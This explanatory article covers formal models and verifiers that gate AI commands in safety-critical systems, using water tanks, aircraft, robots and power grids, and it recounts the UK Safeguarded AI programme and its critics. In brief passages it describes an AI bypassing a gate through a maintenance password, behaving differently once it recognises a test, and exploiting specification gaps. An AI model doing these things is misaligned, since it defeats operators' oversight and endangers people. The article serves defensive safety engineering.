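# Formal models of physical and institutional systems as specifications for checking AI outputs in safety-critical domains

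## How a formal model can check what an AI proposes

A formal model describes a system in mathematics or logic precisely enough for a computer to derive consequences from it. Examples include the equations for power flow in a grid and a hospital guideline rewritten as logical rules. Engineers have long used formal models to design and test equipment. A newer use is to check AI outputs before they take effect. When an AI proposes disconnecting a power line, giving a dose of insulin or braking a car, a program uses the model to predict the result, and the proposal goes ahead only if that result stays within stated limits.

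The check is separate from the AI because an AI's confidence in an action is weak evidence that the action is safe. The central formal claim of *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review of safety checks for robots and vehicles, is that a high probability under the learned model does not imply that an action meets the constraints. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) points out that prompts are not enforceable constraints and that penalties are only soft ones. It treats an AI's output as a proposal that a separate decision procedure must govern. Such procedures are still uncommon for the newest systems. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks, found formal verification and run-time monitoring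 poorly integrated in all four areas.

### The release rule

The check has three parts, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) made the basis of a general programme for AI safety. The formal model predicts what an action would do. The specification defines precisely which states or behaviours of the modelled system are acceptable. The verifier is the procedure that decides or proves whether a proposed action, or a whole controller, meets the specification in the model. A gate between the AI and the system enforces the verdict by releasing only actions that pass.

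Write *x* for the present state of the system, *a* for the proposed action, *f(x, a)* for the state that the model predicts will follow, and *S* for the set of safe states. The release rule is:

release *a* in state *x* only if *f(x, a)* lies in *S*.

For a water tank, *f* is one line of arithmetic, while for a power grid it is a power-flow calculation, which predicts the load on each power line after a switch opens.

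Suppose a 1,000-litre tank contains 900 litres, and an AI that manages the supply proposes pumping in 12 litres a minute for 10 minutes while users draw off between 2 and 5 litres a minute. The final level is the starting level plus ten times the difference between inflow and outflow, and the specification is that the level never exceeds 1,000 litres. Inflow exceeds outflow throughout, so the level is highest at the end, and checking the final level covers the whole ten minutes.

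| What the check allows for | Starting level | Outflow per minute | Predicted level | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average outflow | 900 | 3.5 | 985 | Release |
| Lowest outflow | 900 | 2 | 1,000 | Release, with no margin |
| Lowest outflow, and a level sensor up to 20 litres off | 920 | 2 | 1,020 | Reject |

The tank, the proposal and the limit are the same in every row. The verdict changes with the designer's decision about which uncertainties to count and how. (The middle row passes only because the specification reads "at most 1,000"; "below 1,000" would fail it.)

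Control engineers have a general way to make such checks cautious. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on gates for aircraft and other machines, adds to the model a disturbance that may take any value within known bounds. The model then predicts the set of states that the system could reach, and the gate releases the action only if all of them are safe. The same idea applies to measurement, where the constraints must hold for every state in an uncertainty set around the estimate. That set grows when the data go stale or something blocks a camera's view, so an action that would have passed a moment earlier can fail.

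A cautious check can block safe actions. If the tank actually held 900 litres and users drew 3.5 litres a minute, the rejected action would have brought the level to a harmless 985 litres. A check's false rejection rate is the share of truly safe proposals that it blocks. The check in the first row can make the opposite error. If the true level were 910 litres and the outflow 2 litres a minute, it would predict 985 litres, but the level would reach 1,010 and the tank would overflow. A check's unsafe acceptance rate is the share of truly unsafe proposals that it lets through. Widening the margins lowers the unsafe acceptance rate but raises the false rejection rate.

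Hobbs and colleagues describe how the US Air Force handled this trade-off in Auto GCAS, a system that prevents F-16 fighters from flying into the ground. The unverified controller is a human pilot, but the system follows the same logic as the release rule. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and the system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of its dive. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers therefore drew on a 1995 study in which pilots flew at the ground and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They used it to set the criterion that the automatic manoeuvre should start with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

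### Why staying within the limit is not enough

The set *S* is usually smaller than the set of states that break no limit. Suppose the tank's inlet valve takes two minutes to close and lets in the full 12 litres a minute until it has closed. A tank at 990 litres with the pump running is under its limit. But in those two minutes 24 litres come in and at most 10 go out, so the tank will overflow even if the valve starts closing immediately. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid crashing.

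*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) separates the constraint set, where the system is required to remain, from a safe set *S* inside it. From every state in *S*, some sequence of control actions keeps the system in *S*. This property lets a check of one step at a time support a guarantee about all future steps. When the system is in *S*, the gate releases a proposed action only if it leads to another state in *S*. If the gate rejects the action, a fallback known to keep the system in *S* takes over. Either way, the next decision also starts in *S*, so the same argument applies to every later step.

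Working out *S* in advance is hard for complicated systems. Hobbs and colleagues describe using simulation instead to predict the state after the proposed action and what the fallback would do from there. The gate releases the action only if the fallback reaches a known safe resting state without breaking a limit on the way. In an example from Or, a warehouse robot moves at 1.2 metres a second, needs a quarter of a second to react and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared. With a margin of 0.2 metres, it needs 0.95 metres to stop. If a pallet blocks the view, so that the robot can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear floor, the gate should refuse the movement even if the AI's plan seems plausible.

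### Blocking, correcting and falling back

When a gate blocks an action, a simple, trusted action or controller, called the fallback, takes over. For the tank, the fallback can be to leave the pump off, since a pump that stays off cannot cause an overflow. An aircraft cannot be safely switched off in flight, and Hobbs and colleagues give circling as a typical resting state for one with fixed wings. A gate that replaces or corrects a rejected action, as well as blocking it, is called a shield.

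*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced shields to machine learning and generates them automatically from a specification and a simplified model of the environment. A shield treats the AI as a black box. As *Follow the STARs* (2025) defines it, a shield intervenes if and only if the system would otherwise be certain to violate the specification. According to the 2017 paper, the method's main drawback is that someone has to supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

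A shield can switch to a backup action or adjust the one the AI proposed. In the third row of the table, a switching shield would turn the pump off. An adjusting shield would choose the permitted action closest to the proposal, either cutting the flow from 12 litres a minute to 10 (920 + 100 − 20 = 1,000) or stopping after eight minutes. Wang and colleagues note that switching restricts the AI least in principle, because it acts only at the edge of the safe set, but that it can make a machine jerk back and forth when the AI keeps driving it to that edge. Adjustment is smoother but requires solving an optimisation problem in every control cycle. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists a fallback for when that optimisation fails among the things a safety filter needs.

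The quality of the fallback matters even when it never runs. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) observes that an ineffective fallback forces the filter to intervene often, because the fallback could rescue the system from fewer states. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs by the set of states in which each leaves the proposed action unchanged.

### Checking at run time or proving in advance

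The release rule checks one action in one state at run time. The older approach is to prove at design time that the controller is safe in every state it can reach. This is possible for small controllers. Suppose one reads the tank level every minute and pumps 12 litres a minute only if the level is below 900 litres. If the level is below 900, a minute of pumping raises it by at most 10 litres. If the level is 900 or above, the pump is off and the level falls. These two cases cover every possible level, so a tank that starts at or below 910 litres never rises above 910.

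According to Hobbs and colleagues, large neural network controllers are often too complex for rigorous guarantees. A design-time proof must also be redone after each update. A run-time check does not depend on the AI's size or version, but it must finish before the action is due.

In most practical designs, engineers prove in advance that a certain region is safe and test at run time whether the next state lies in it. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes ModelPlex, a tool that does most of the proof beforehand and leaves a few conditions to check against measurements during operation. Designers can choose how much to prove beforehand. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops even the advance proof of the fallback controller, because the system also checks that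 controller's plans at run time. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this can work because the system continues with the last plan that passed if the fallback controller fails to find a new safe one.

### Specifications about time and chance

"The level is at most 1,000 litres" describes a single moment. Many requirements concern a stretch of time, and temporal logic states them exactly with a few operators. *Always* means at every moment from now on. *Until* links two conditions, as in "the inlet stays shut until an operator confirms that the drain is clear." In the standard reading, the confirmation must eventually come, which the English sentence leaves open. A deadline such as *within ten minutes* limits the wait. In Platzer's logic, a formula closely related to *always* states that a property holds after every possible run of a given system.

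A precisely stated requirement can still be impossible to meet. Suppose a specification requires the level in a tank to fall from 950 litres to below 900 within ten minutes. With the pump off and an outflow of 2 litres per minute, the level falls only to 930, and even an outflow of 5 litres per minute brings it to exactly 900, so no controller of the inlet pump can meet the requirement.

A filter can fail to enforce a requirement that has no deadline. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) constructs a filter that intervenes only when the AI's action would make the specification impossible to satisfy, and notes that keeping it possible does not guarantee that it will be satisfied. For example, if a tank must be drained *eventually*, the AI can postpone draining it forever without triggering the filter, as long as it could still be drained later.

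A specification can also limit the probability of failure, for example by requiring that the chance of an overflow during any one action be below one in a thousand. This requirement sits between the average and the worst case in the table, and needs more knowledge than either, because the designer must know how often each outflow occurs as well as its range. Small chances add up, so a probability bound means little unless the specification gives the period it covers. A week contains 1,008 ten-minute actions, and if each carried an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of overflow, the chance of getting through the week without one would be about 36%.

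### What every guarantee assumes

Each of these guarantees holds provided that the model and data are accurate, the specification is complete and nothing bypasses the gate.

The tank model assumes that users draw at least 2 litres a minute. If the main customer closes for a holiday and the outflow drops to zero, the proposed action leaves 1,020 litres in the tank, even if the sensor is accurate and the arithmetic is correct. A difference between the real system and the model, or the data fed to the model, is called a model mismatch.

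Checking requires true data as well as an accurate model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of AI systems that plan with learned models of their surroundings, concludes that safety cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone, since errors also enter through observations, memory, execution and feedback. In Or's warehouse robot example, the instruction is harmless, but an out-of-date map shows the aisle as clear. A low-level controller that relies on the map accepts the speed, and no software fails before the robot crashes.

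If the specification is incomplete, a check can work as intended and still approve an unsafe order. For example, a gate that tests only for overflow will approve an order to leave the pump off until the tank runs dry.

The last condition is that the AI must not be able to bypass the gate, as it could if it also held a password to the pump's maintenance panel. *Proof of Execution* (2026) deals with this by giving credentials only to the component that carries out actions, and it includes the remaining deployment assumptions as named terms in its error bound. The gate also has to be running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses that the safety argument for a standard switching design holds only if the fallback controller and the decision logic execute in every control cycle, so a crash of the operating system beneath them is enough to invalidate it.

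Verification and validation deal with different items on this list. Verification establishes that something is correct within the model, for example that no released action overfills the tank, given these equations. Validation tests whether the model matches the real system, for instance by running the pump for ten minutes and comparing the measured rise with the predicted one. Platzer illustrates the difference with a model of a bouncing ball, proved never to fall through the floor or rise above its starting height. Renaming the model's file from "bouncing-ball" to "car" and repeating the proof would not make any car safer. The model is also inaccurate for real balls, because the proof assumes a bounce that loses no energy.

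Validation can continue after the system goes into service. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) acknowledges that every model deviates somewhat from the real system, and adds a monitor that checks whether the model allows each observed change. The tank model allows a rise of 70 to 100 litres over the ten minutes, so a measured rise of 110 would contradict it, and the fallback could shut the pump. But if each reading may be off by 20 litres in either direction, the true rise could be anywhere from 70 to 150 litres. It may therefore be within the allowed range, and the measurement doesn't justify an alarm. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends such monitors to imperfect sensors. It also makes clear that a monitor can detect a wrong model only from physical effects that have already begun, whereas a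 gate can discard a wrong command before it reaches the machinery.

### Models of physics and models of rules

The tank model is physical. Its form comes from the conservation of water, its numbers come from measurement, and a further measurement can prove it wrong. Many limits on an AI's actions come instead from rules that people wrote, usually for other people to read. Al-Refai and colleagues count these legal and procedural limits alongside operational and physical ones.

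Suppose the waterworks has a rule that nobody may fill the tank above 95% unless the duty engineer agrees. Formalising the rule, or turning it into logic, requires decisions that the text leaves open. Someone must settle whether one agreement covers a single filling or a whole shift, what applies when the post is vacant, and whether a nearby fire suspends the rule. Some of the answers are exceptions that everyone at the works knows but nobody wrote down. Other questions have no answer in the rule, and the check should then refer the case to a person. A gate can include this outcome, called escalation, among its possible decisions.

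This changes which part of the check is difficult. For the physical tank, *S* is a single inequality, and the hard part is getting *f* right. For the rule, it is trivial to predict that the level will pass 950 litres, and nearly all the difficulty is in defining what is acceptable and establishing facts, such as whether the engineer really agreed.

Errors in a model of rules are also harder to notice. Dai and colleagues observe that an action that violates a structural constraint, such as a capacity limit, is infeasible or hard to certify. But an action that breaks a staff rule usually still works. For example, the tank can fill to 960 litres without permission, and the sensors show nothing unusual. Validating the model therefore means asking the people who wrote or apply the rules, and testing it on cases where they already agree on the right answer. If they disagree about a case, no physical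 measurement can settle it.

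## The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal and the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Most of the systems that people would like AI to run are harder to model than a water tank. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed building models, specifications and verifiers for these systems too, with AI doing much of the work, and called the approach guaranteed safe AI. David Dalrymple, one of the paper's two lead authors, was already directing a programme to put it into practice, *Safeguarded AI*, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The £59 million programme originally aimed to put an AI in charge of something like a power grid, with a gate to check its outputs. It has since turned to securing software.

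### What the proposal asks for

Under the 2024 definition, a guaranteed safe system comes with a quantitative guarantee that meets three criteria. The specification must encode how much risk society will accept, which people should ideally decide through collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a proof, a bound on the probability of failure or something of comparable strength. The model must cover every future effect of the AI that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should over-approximate, which means allowing everything the real system might do, even if it also allows things the system would never do. For example, a model in which a town draws between 2 and 5 litres of water a minute over-approximates a town that always draws between 3 and 5.

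The model lets the specification limit the outcomes of an AI's output, such as the water level that a command leads to. Without a model, a check can only restrict the output itself, for instance by refusing any command above 12 litres a minute.

The authors grade each part by how much safety it would give if someone managed to build it.

| Part | Weak grades | Middle grades | Strong grades |
|---|---|---|---|
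| World model (0–5) | No model, or a trained black-box simulator (0–1) | Causal models, perhaps machine-written, that human experts audit in full (3) | Models with a proof that they soundly abstract physical law (4); a specification that holds in every possible world, so that no model is necessary (5) |
| Specification (0–7) | None, human judges, or plain-language rules that a black-box AI interprets (0–2) | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties (3) | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties (6); everything people might want in all contexts (7) |
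| Verifier (0–10) | No guarantee, ad hoc tests or standard tests (0–2) | Automated searches for failures (4–5); sampling that would cover every case if it ran forever (6–7) | A known limit on what a finite search has missed (8); a sound bound on the probability of failure, including outright proof (9); a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends a verifier at grade 8 or above for strong guarantees. It gives models that engineers write by hand a grade of 4 or 5, which is generous because grade 4 requires a formal proof that the model follows from physics, and the equation for a water tank does not normally come with one.

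A single system can combine models of different strictness, such as a strict model of its sensors and a loose one of the people around it. For people, the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal suggests listing the actions a person might take, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the specification to hold for every one. This keeps the model readable because nobody has to explain why a person would choose one action over another.

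Specifications are also difficult to write because a vague notion such as harm has to be replaced with something measurable. A measure that tracks harm well in ordinary use can stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against the measure. A rule that was adequate for a weak controller may therefore be too loose for a strong one, even if nothing else about the system has changed.

### Why testing runs out

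Developers mostly assess AI systems by asking them a fixed set of questions or by having skilled people try to provoke failures (red-teaming). Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding document, points out that failing such a test is good evidence of a safety problem, but passing is poor evidence that there is none, because users will try things that the testers did not.

Testing every state is impractical even for a simple physical system. A grid with 100 switchable lines has 2^100 switching states, or about 10^30. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years, even without accounting for demand, weather and faults. A proof can cover all the states at once, as the two-case proof for the tank controller did.

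Testing can still support a statistical claim. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a self-driving car covers a million miles without intervention, so one may conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is limited evidence, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of covering that distance without a failure. Reaching 95% confidence would take about three million failure-free miles. The conclusion also may not hold if conditions change. Human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, and an AI that can recognise a test might behave differently outside it.

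A proof about the same car would also have to rely on an assumption about other drivers. The advantage of a proof is that this assumption is written in the model, where a regulator can read it and object to it.

The proposal's historical argument is that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers understood the theory better. This is good evidence for modelling but weaker evidence for proof, because structural engineers work with estimates and safety margins.

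### A certificate worked through

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* pages define a proof certificate as an efficiently checkable argument that a controller, combined with a model, satisfies its specification.

Suppose an upper tank drains into a lower one, and a controller has to empty both for maintenance without the lower tank ever exceeding 1,000 litres. Each minute it lets a tenth of the upper tank's water into the lower tank and a twentieth of the lower tank's water out to the drain. With *u* and *l* for the litres in the upper and lower tanks, the model is:

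next *u* = 0.9*u*

next *l* = 0.95*l* + 0.1*u*

The upper tank starts with 600 litres and the lower with 300. In the first minute the lower tank rises to 345, so nobody can prove it safe by showing that its level only falls. The total, *B* = *u* + *l*, does the job, because three things are true of it:

- *B* starts at 900, which is below 1,000.
- *B* never rises, since each minute the drain removes *l*/20 and nothing comes in.
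- Whenever *B* is at most 1,000, so is *l*, because the upper tank cannot hold a negative amount.

The lower tank therefore never overflows, however long the system runs. A function used this way is called a barrier function because the system can't cross from its safe side to its unsafe side.

A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles down, and *V* = 2*u* + *l* is one for this system. After one minute its value is 1.8*u* + 0.1*u* + 0.95*l*, which equals 0.95*V*, so *V* shrinks by 5% a minute from any starting point. It falls from 1,500 to about 69 in an hour, by which time the tanks are nearly empty.

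Finding *V* takes some trial and error. The plain sum of the two levels, for example, fails because it does not shrink during a minute that begins with the lower tank empty. Once *V* is found, checking it takes one line of algebra. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann gives Lyapunov functions as the standard example of an object that is much easier to check than to find. Nobody could write such a function by hand for a neural network that controls a power grid, so Ammann proposes training a second network to serve as the certificate.

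### The gatekeeper workflow

Dalrymple planned to use this gap between finding and checking to get useful work from AI systems that nobody has to trust. The whole arrangement was called a gatekeeper.

Domain experts and AI assistants first write the model and the specification together. The AI might extract data from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and scientific papers and propose equations that fit it. Teams of people then audit the result, because every later step depends on it being correct. The specification can be subtle. One of Dalrymple's examples limits the probability that a controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing.

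Other AI systems then train a controller and look for a certificate. The plan was to adapt a large general-purpose model, by fine-tuning, pruning or similar means, into a network that is easier to verify. If a proposed certificate fails, the checker returns a counterexample. For example, if an AI had proposed the lower tank's level alone as a barrier, the checker could return the state with 600 litres in the upper tank and 300 in the lower, and the next round of training would take that state into account.

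The checker is the part that has to be trustworthy, and it can be small. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a proof checker takes a few hundred lines of code, which people can read or verify. The AI's motives and how it found the certificate do not matter, because the checker rejects faulty proofs.

After people have approved the deployment, a monitor compares what happens with what the model allows. Suppose a leaking valve adds 20 litres a minute to the upper tank. In the first minute the drain removes only 15 litres, so the total rises from 900 to 905, which the model doesn't allow. The monitor then switches to a backup controller, which closes the valve between the tanks to protect the lower one. In Dalrymple's plan, backups perform less well than the main controller but carry stronger guarantees over a wider range of situations. Dalrymple and colleagues add that an operator can deploy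 a controller for only a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again or give way to a safe mode. A shorter period is also easier to verify.

Version 1.1 of Dalrymple's plan, an early revision, loosened the standard by allowing grade 7 verifiers, provided they also actively search for failures. A grade 7 verifier's estimates become exact only with unlimited computing, so at any given moment their error is unknown. The Guaranteed Safe AI paper had required at least grade 8 for a strong guarantee.

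### What ARIA planned and what it did

The programme was to end with a demonstration in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. An AI controller or planning tool would have to beat existing operations on both performance and robustness. Dalrymple's candidates included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, running clinical trials and allocating mobile-phone signals. A suitable domain had settled science, measurements that could be obtained, behaviour not dominated by small differences in the starting state, and an existing method to compare against. In June 2025, after the blackout in Spain and Portugal, Dalrymple (2025) was still arguing in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* that power grids need AI with mathematical guarantees of safety.

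ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* offered a single organisation £18 million for the machine-learning work, with applications due by 1 October 2025. ARIA then cancelled the selection. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an ARIA interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than expected, and that many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive soon without it. Dalrymple had come to think that ARIA would more likely than not select no team, and a colleague asked why they should not stop at once. As the May 2026 thesis records, ARIA moved the £18 million to the programme's open-source tools for writing models and checking proofs.

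In 2026 ARIA also cancelled the planned second phase of cyber-physical applications, which would have put AI in control of physical systems. First-phase projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, kept their funding to the end of their terms. ARIA again cited the speed of AI progress, and added that events had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The demonstration was meant to offer the world a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service, but that argument became much weaker once such services were selling powerful AI to anyone. ARIA moved the applications work to cybersecurity, where it judged the need most acute and urgent. Another reason, which Dalrymple had given in the November interview, was that results come back faster in information technology.

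Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, then took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser. The first plan was made in the hope of an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers, but Ammann's thesis describes a timely consensus as less likely now. Energy, transport and medical devices are still listed as later applications, to follow as the tools mature, although the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. By December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams on its *Safeguarded AI* page to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking each result.

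ARIA stopped before testing a gatekeeper on a grid. It based that decision on a forecast about AI progress and a judgement about where the money would do most good. The programme has therefore produced no evidence on whether the full workflow succeeds on a physical system.

The change of field also affects what later results can show. Security offers a good precedent. Ammann cites a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA in which formally verified software, including an operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attack on real machines, one of them a helicopter. But a program is already a formal object, so a model can match it almost exactly, although Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. The gap between a set of equations and a patient is much wider. A verified firewall, which Dalrymple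 favoured as a first demonstration, would therefore show a lot about how much effort proofs take but very little about whether anyone can model a grid well enough.

### Objections and replies

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of the proponents, identifies Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* as the two most substantive critiques.

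Dickson's main point is that proofs are about systems of symbols, and the physical world is not a system of symbols. The essay's best example is the Mars rover Perseverance. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the landing software would not make it fail, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even a perfect proof of the software would have left the other 80%. Dickson knows of no engineered system that comes with a proof of how it will behave physically, and concludes that engineers can offer estimates but not guarantees.

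Martinez Suñe objects that a zero failure rate was never part of the proposal, since a specification can itself be a limit on the probability of harm. This is a fair reading of the 2024 definition. Dalrymple and colleagues also show how the guarantee can account for uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* in each step, a controller proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. For a controller that acts once a minute, with *ε* at one in 100,000, this lower bound is 98.6% for a day and 65% for a 30-day month.

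The formula is sound, but no proof gives the value of *ε*. Someone has to estimate it by comparing the model with the real system, and that estimate is open to all the doubts about testing that motivated the proposal. So Dickson is right that confidence in the physical claim comes from testing. The proof lets testers concentrate on the model, without also having to search through everything the controller might do.

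One objection is that the world is too complicated to model. The proponents reply that a model need not be exact if it over-approximates, meaning that it allows for at least everything that could happen. For example, engineers can prove that a tank won't overflow without predicting when each household runs a bath. A critic responding to the proponents' post calls it "risible" to claim that such models can be both sound and informative. This goes too far for machines, since aircraft engineers already bound disturbances in this way, as Hobbs and colleagues describe. The criticism is much stronger when the model has to cover people. A commenter on the same post asks how anyone would over-approximate human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. If the model allowed for everything a persuasive message might lead someone to do, a check based on it would block nearly every message.

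Steve Omohundro, replying to Dickson, argues that physics already has a complete formal account of everyday phenomena. Other commenters dispute whether anyone could derive the freezing point of water from that account without using experimental results. This dispute does not affect a gate on a pump or a grid, because its designers would take their numbers from measurements either way. Omohundro's more useful reply is that engineers can design a system so that its safety is provable, and do not need a method that works on any existing system. This option is available for a controller, a valve or a computer chip, but not for a patient.

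Some specifications set no limit on what has to be modelled. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that would verify, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to people would require a simulation of the human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately minimal cell. A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that he chose an impossible version of the problem, since the paper elsewhere suggests only synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

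The paper includes both versions, and the narrow one is far easier. It needs a list and a method of comparing sequences with it. It is feasible because it leaves so much out, but a dangerous sequence missing from the list would pass. The same difference arises in software. According to another reply to Omohundro, a program can carry a proof that it never drives two motors in opposite directions at once. Proving that the same program will never trigger an unknown bug in some database elsewhere on the internet would require a model of that database and of everything else the program might reach. A guarantee is realistic when the operator can list the parts of the system that the specification refers to.

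Even a perfect model needs data on the system's present state, and Dickson says that obtaining such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling a real system. Dickson gives the example of Google researchers who mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. That example does not apply to narrow domains. A check on a tank needs only a level and a flow, with a margin around each, and ARIA's criteria excluded fields where good measurements are hard to get. But Dickson's remark about cost also applies to ordinary engineering, and the proponents say less about that.

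**The proof may describe a different machine.** Someone who receives a DNA synthesiser with a valid certificate still has to know that the certificate describes that particular machine, with its actual circuits and no hidden changes. Dickson expects this to require intensive and continuous physical inspection. Ammann largely concedes the point. The 2026 thesis lists the problem among the programme's open challenges and cites cryptography and supply-chain security as fields that could help.

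The guarantee holds only if the main model matches the real system, and run-time monitoring checks for mismatches. The critic who called over-approximation risible approves of monitoring but overlooks this condition in calling it pointless for anyone who believes in the guarantee. However, a monitor can detect a mismatch only through its physical effects, and by then it may be too late for the backup to help. The backup also has to work in the very circumstances that the main model does not cover, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues want the backup's own model to make fewer assumptions.

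Hatfield-Dodds adds that modern AI models have far too many weights to reason about. A run-time gate avoids this problem by checking the model's actions instead of its weights. ARIA's plan to certify neural controllers in advance still required reasoning about weights, so it had to rely on making the controllers smaller and more regular. Even then, a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the network that runs, because computers round numbers.

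Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a world model does not solve the problem of safety, because someone must still show that the model matches reality, and that time might be better spent asking directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method rests on beliefs about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. Both are right, but they disagree about how useful it is to make those beliefs explicit. A hydrologist can read "outflow is never below 2 litres a minute" and know when it would be false, but could learn nothing by reading a neural network's weights. This benefit depends on someone who knows the system reading the model, and a model of a national grid is much longer than the hydrologist's one sentence.

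### What cheaper proof changes

Dickson granted that AI would help with proving, but doubted that it would help with modelling and specification until very late. AI has quickly become useful for proving. In the 2024 exchange, Omohundro passed on forecasts that it would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and it now does. ARIA is funding tools for people and AI to write models together, betting that AI can help with modelling and specification sooner than Dickson expected.

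As proofs become easier to produce, the remaining risk lies increasingly in what they assume, and Ammann writes that trust concentrates in the specifications and surrounding assumptions. The checker rejects every faulty certificate an AI proposes for the two tanks, so these pose no risk. But if the model omits the leaking valve, the checker will accept a valid proof that applies only to tanks without a leak.

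An AI can also exploit gaps in the specification. Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is harder for an AI to game than a set of tests, since the AI must prove its claim for every case. But the proof covers only the claim as written. If the engineers require that the lower tank never exceed 1,000 litres, but forget to require that the tanks end up empty, the easiest controller to certify is one that keeps both valves shut, and a stronger search finds such solutions sooner.

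Ammann's response is to fund software that shows reviewers the edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions in a model before they approve it. The thesis leaves open how much of that reviewing AI can do, because this depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI systems are. If the same assistant drafts the model and searches for the proof, assuming a little too much in the model would make the proof easier to find, so the two jobs need separate scrutiny. Measurement has not sped up along with proof, so a waterworks that needs to know how much water a town draws in winter still has to meter it through a winter.

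## Checking AI commands to a transmission grid

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations to towns and large factories. Its operators keep lines from overloading by changing how much each generator produces (redispatch), or by opening and closing switches so that power takes other routes. As a last resort they disconnect customers (load shedding). An AI agent could propose any of these commands. ARIA stopped before testing a gatekeeper on a grid, but other researchers have built smaller gates and tried them on simulated networks.

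Grids suit this kind of check better than most systems because engineers have calculated power flows for decades and mandatory reliability standards already define much of what counts as acceptable. According to Dai and colleagues, grid operators work under explicit invariants: supply equals demand, flows respect thermal and voltage limits, and the system stays stable after a credible contingency.

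### How the model predicts power flows

A grid model is a network of buses joined by lines. A bus is a point where lines, generators and customers connect, such as a substation. A power-flow calculation finds the load on every line from what each generator produces and each customer draws. Power spreads over all the paths between buses, and more of it takes the paths that impede it less, so operators can't simply send it down a chosen line.

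The voltage on a grid rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second, and the buses are slightly out of step with one another. A bus's angle, *δ*, measures how far ahead it is in the cycle. For a line without resistance between buses *i* and *j*, the active power, which is the part that does useful work, is

*P* = *V<sub>i</sub>* *V<sub>j</sub>* *b* sin(*δ<sub>i</sub>* − *δ<sub>j</sub>*),

where *V* is the voltage at each end and *b* measures how easily the line conducts. The full model, called AC power flow after alternating current, adds resistance and a second set of equations for reactive power. Reactive power moves back and forth in each cycle without doing any net work, but it takes up room on the lines and helps to hold up the voltage.

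The DC power-flow model sets every voltage to its nominal value, ignores resistance and replaces the sine of the angle difference with the angle difference itself. The flow on a line becomes *b*(*δ<sub>i</sub>* − *δ<sub>j</sub>*), which a computer can solve for the whole network in one pass. The grid still runs on alternating current, but the model is called DC because its formula resembles the one for a direct-current circuit. Replacing the sine introduces a small error, about 0.5% at a difference of 10 degrees and 5% at 30.

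Leaving out voltage and reactive power matters more. A DC check can't detect that the voltage at a distant town has sagged too low, because the DC model sets every voltage to its normal value. It can also underestimate the load on a line. Active and reactive power combine like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, so a line carrying 100 units of active power and 70 of reactive power has a load of √(100² + 70²), or about 122. If the line's rating is 120, it is overloaded, but the DC check misses this because it includes only the 100 units of active power.

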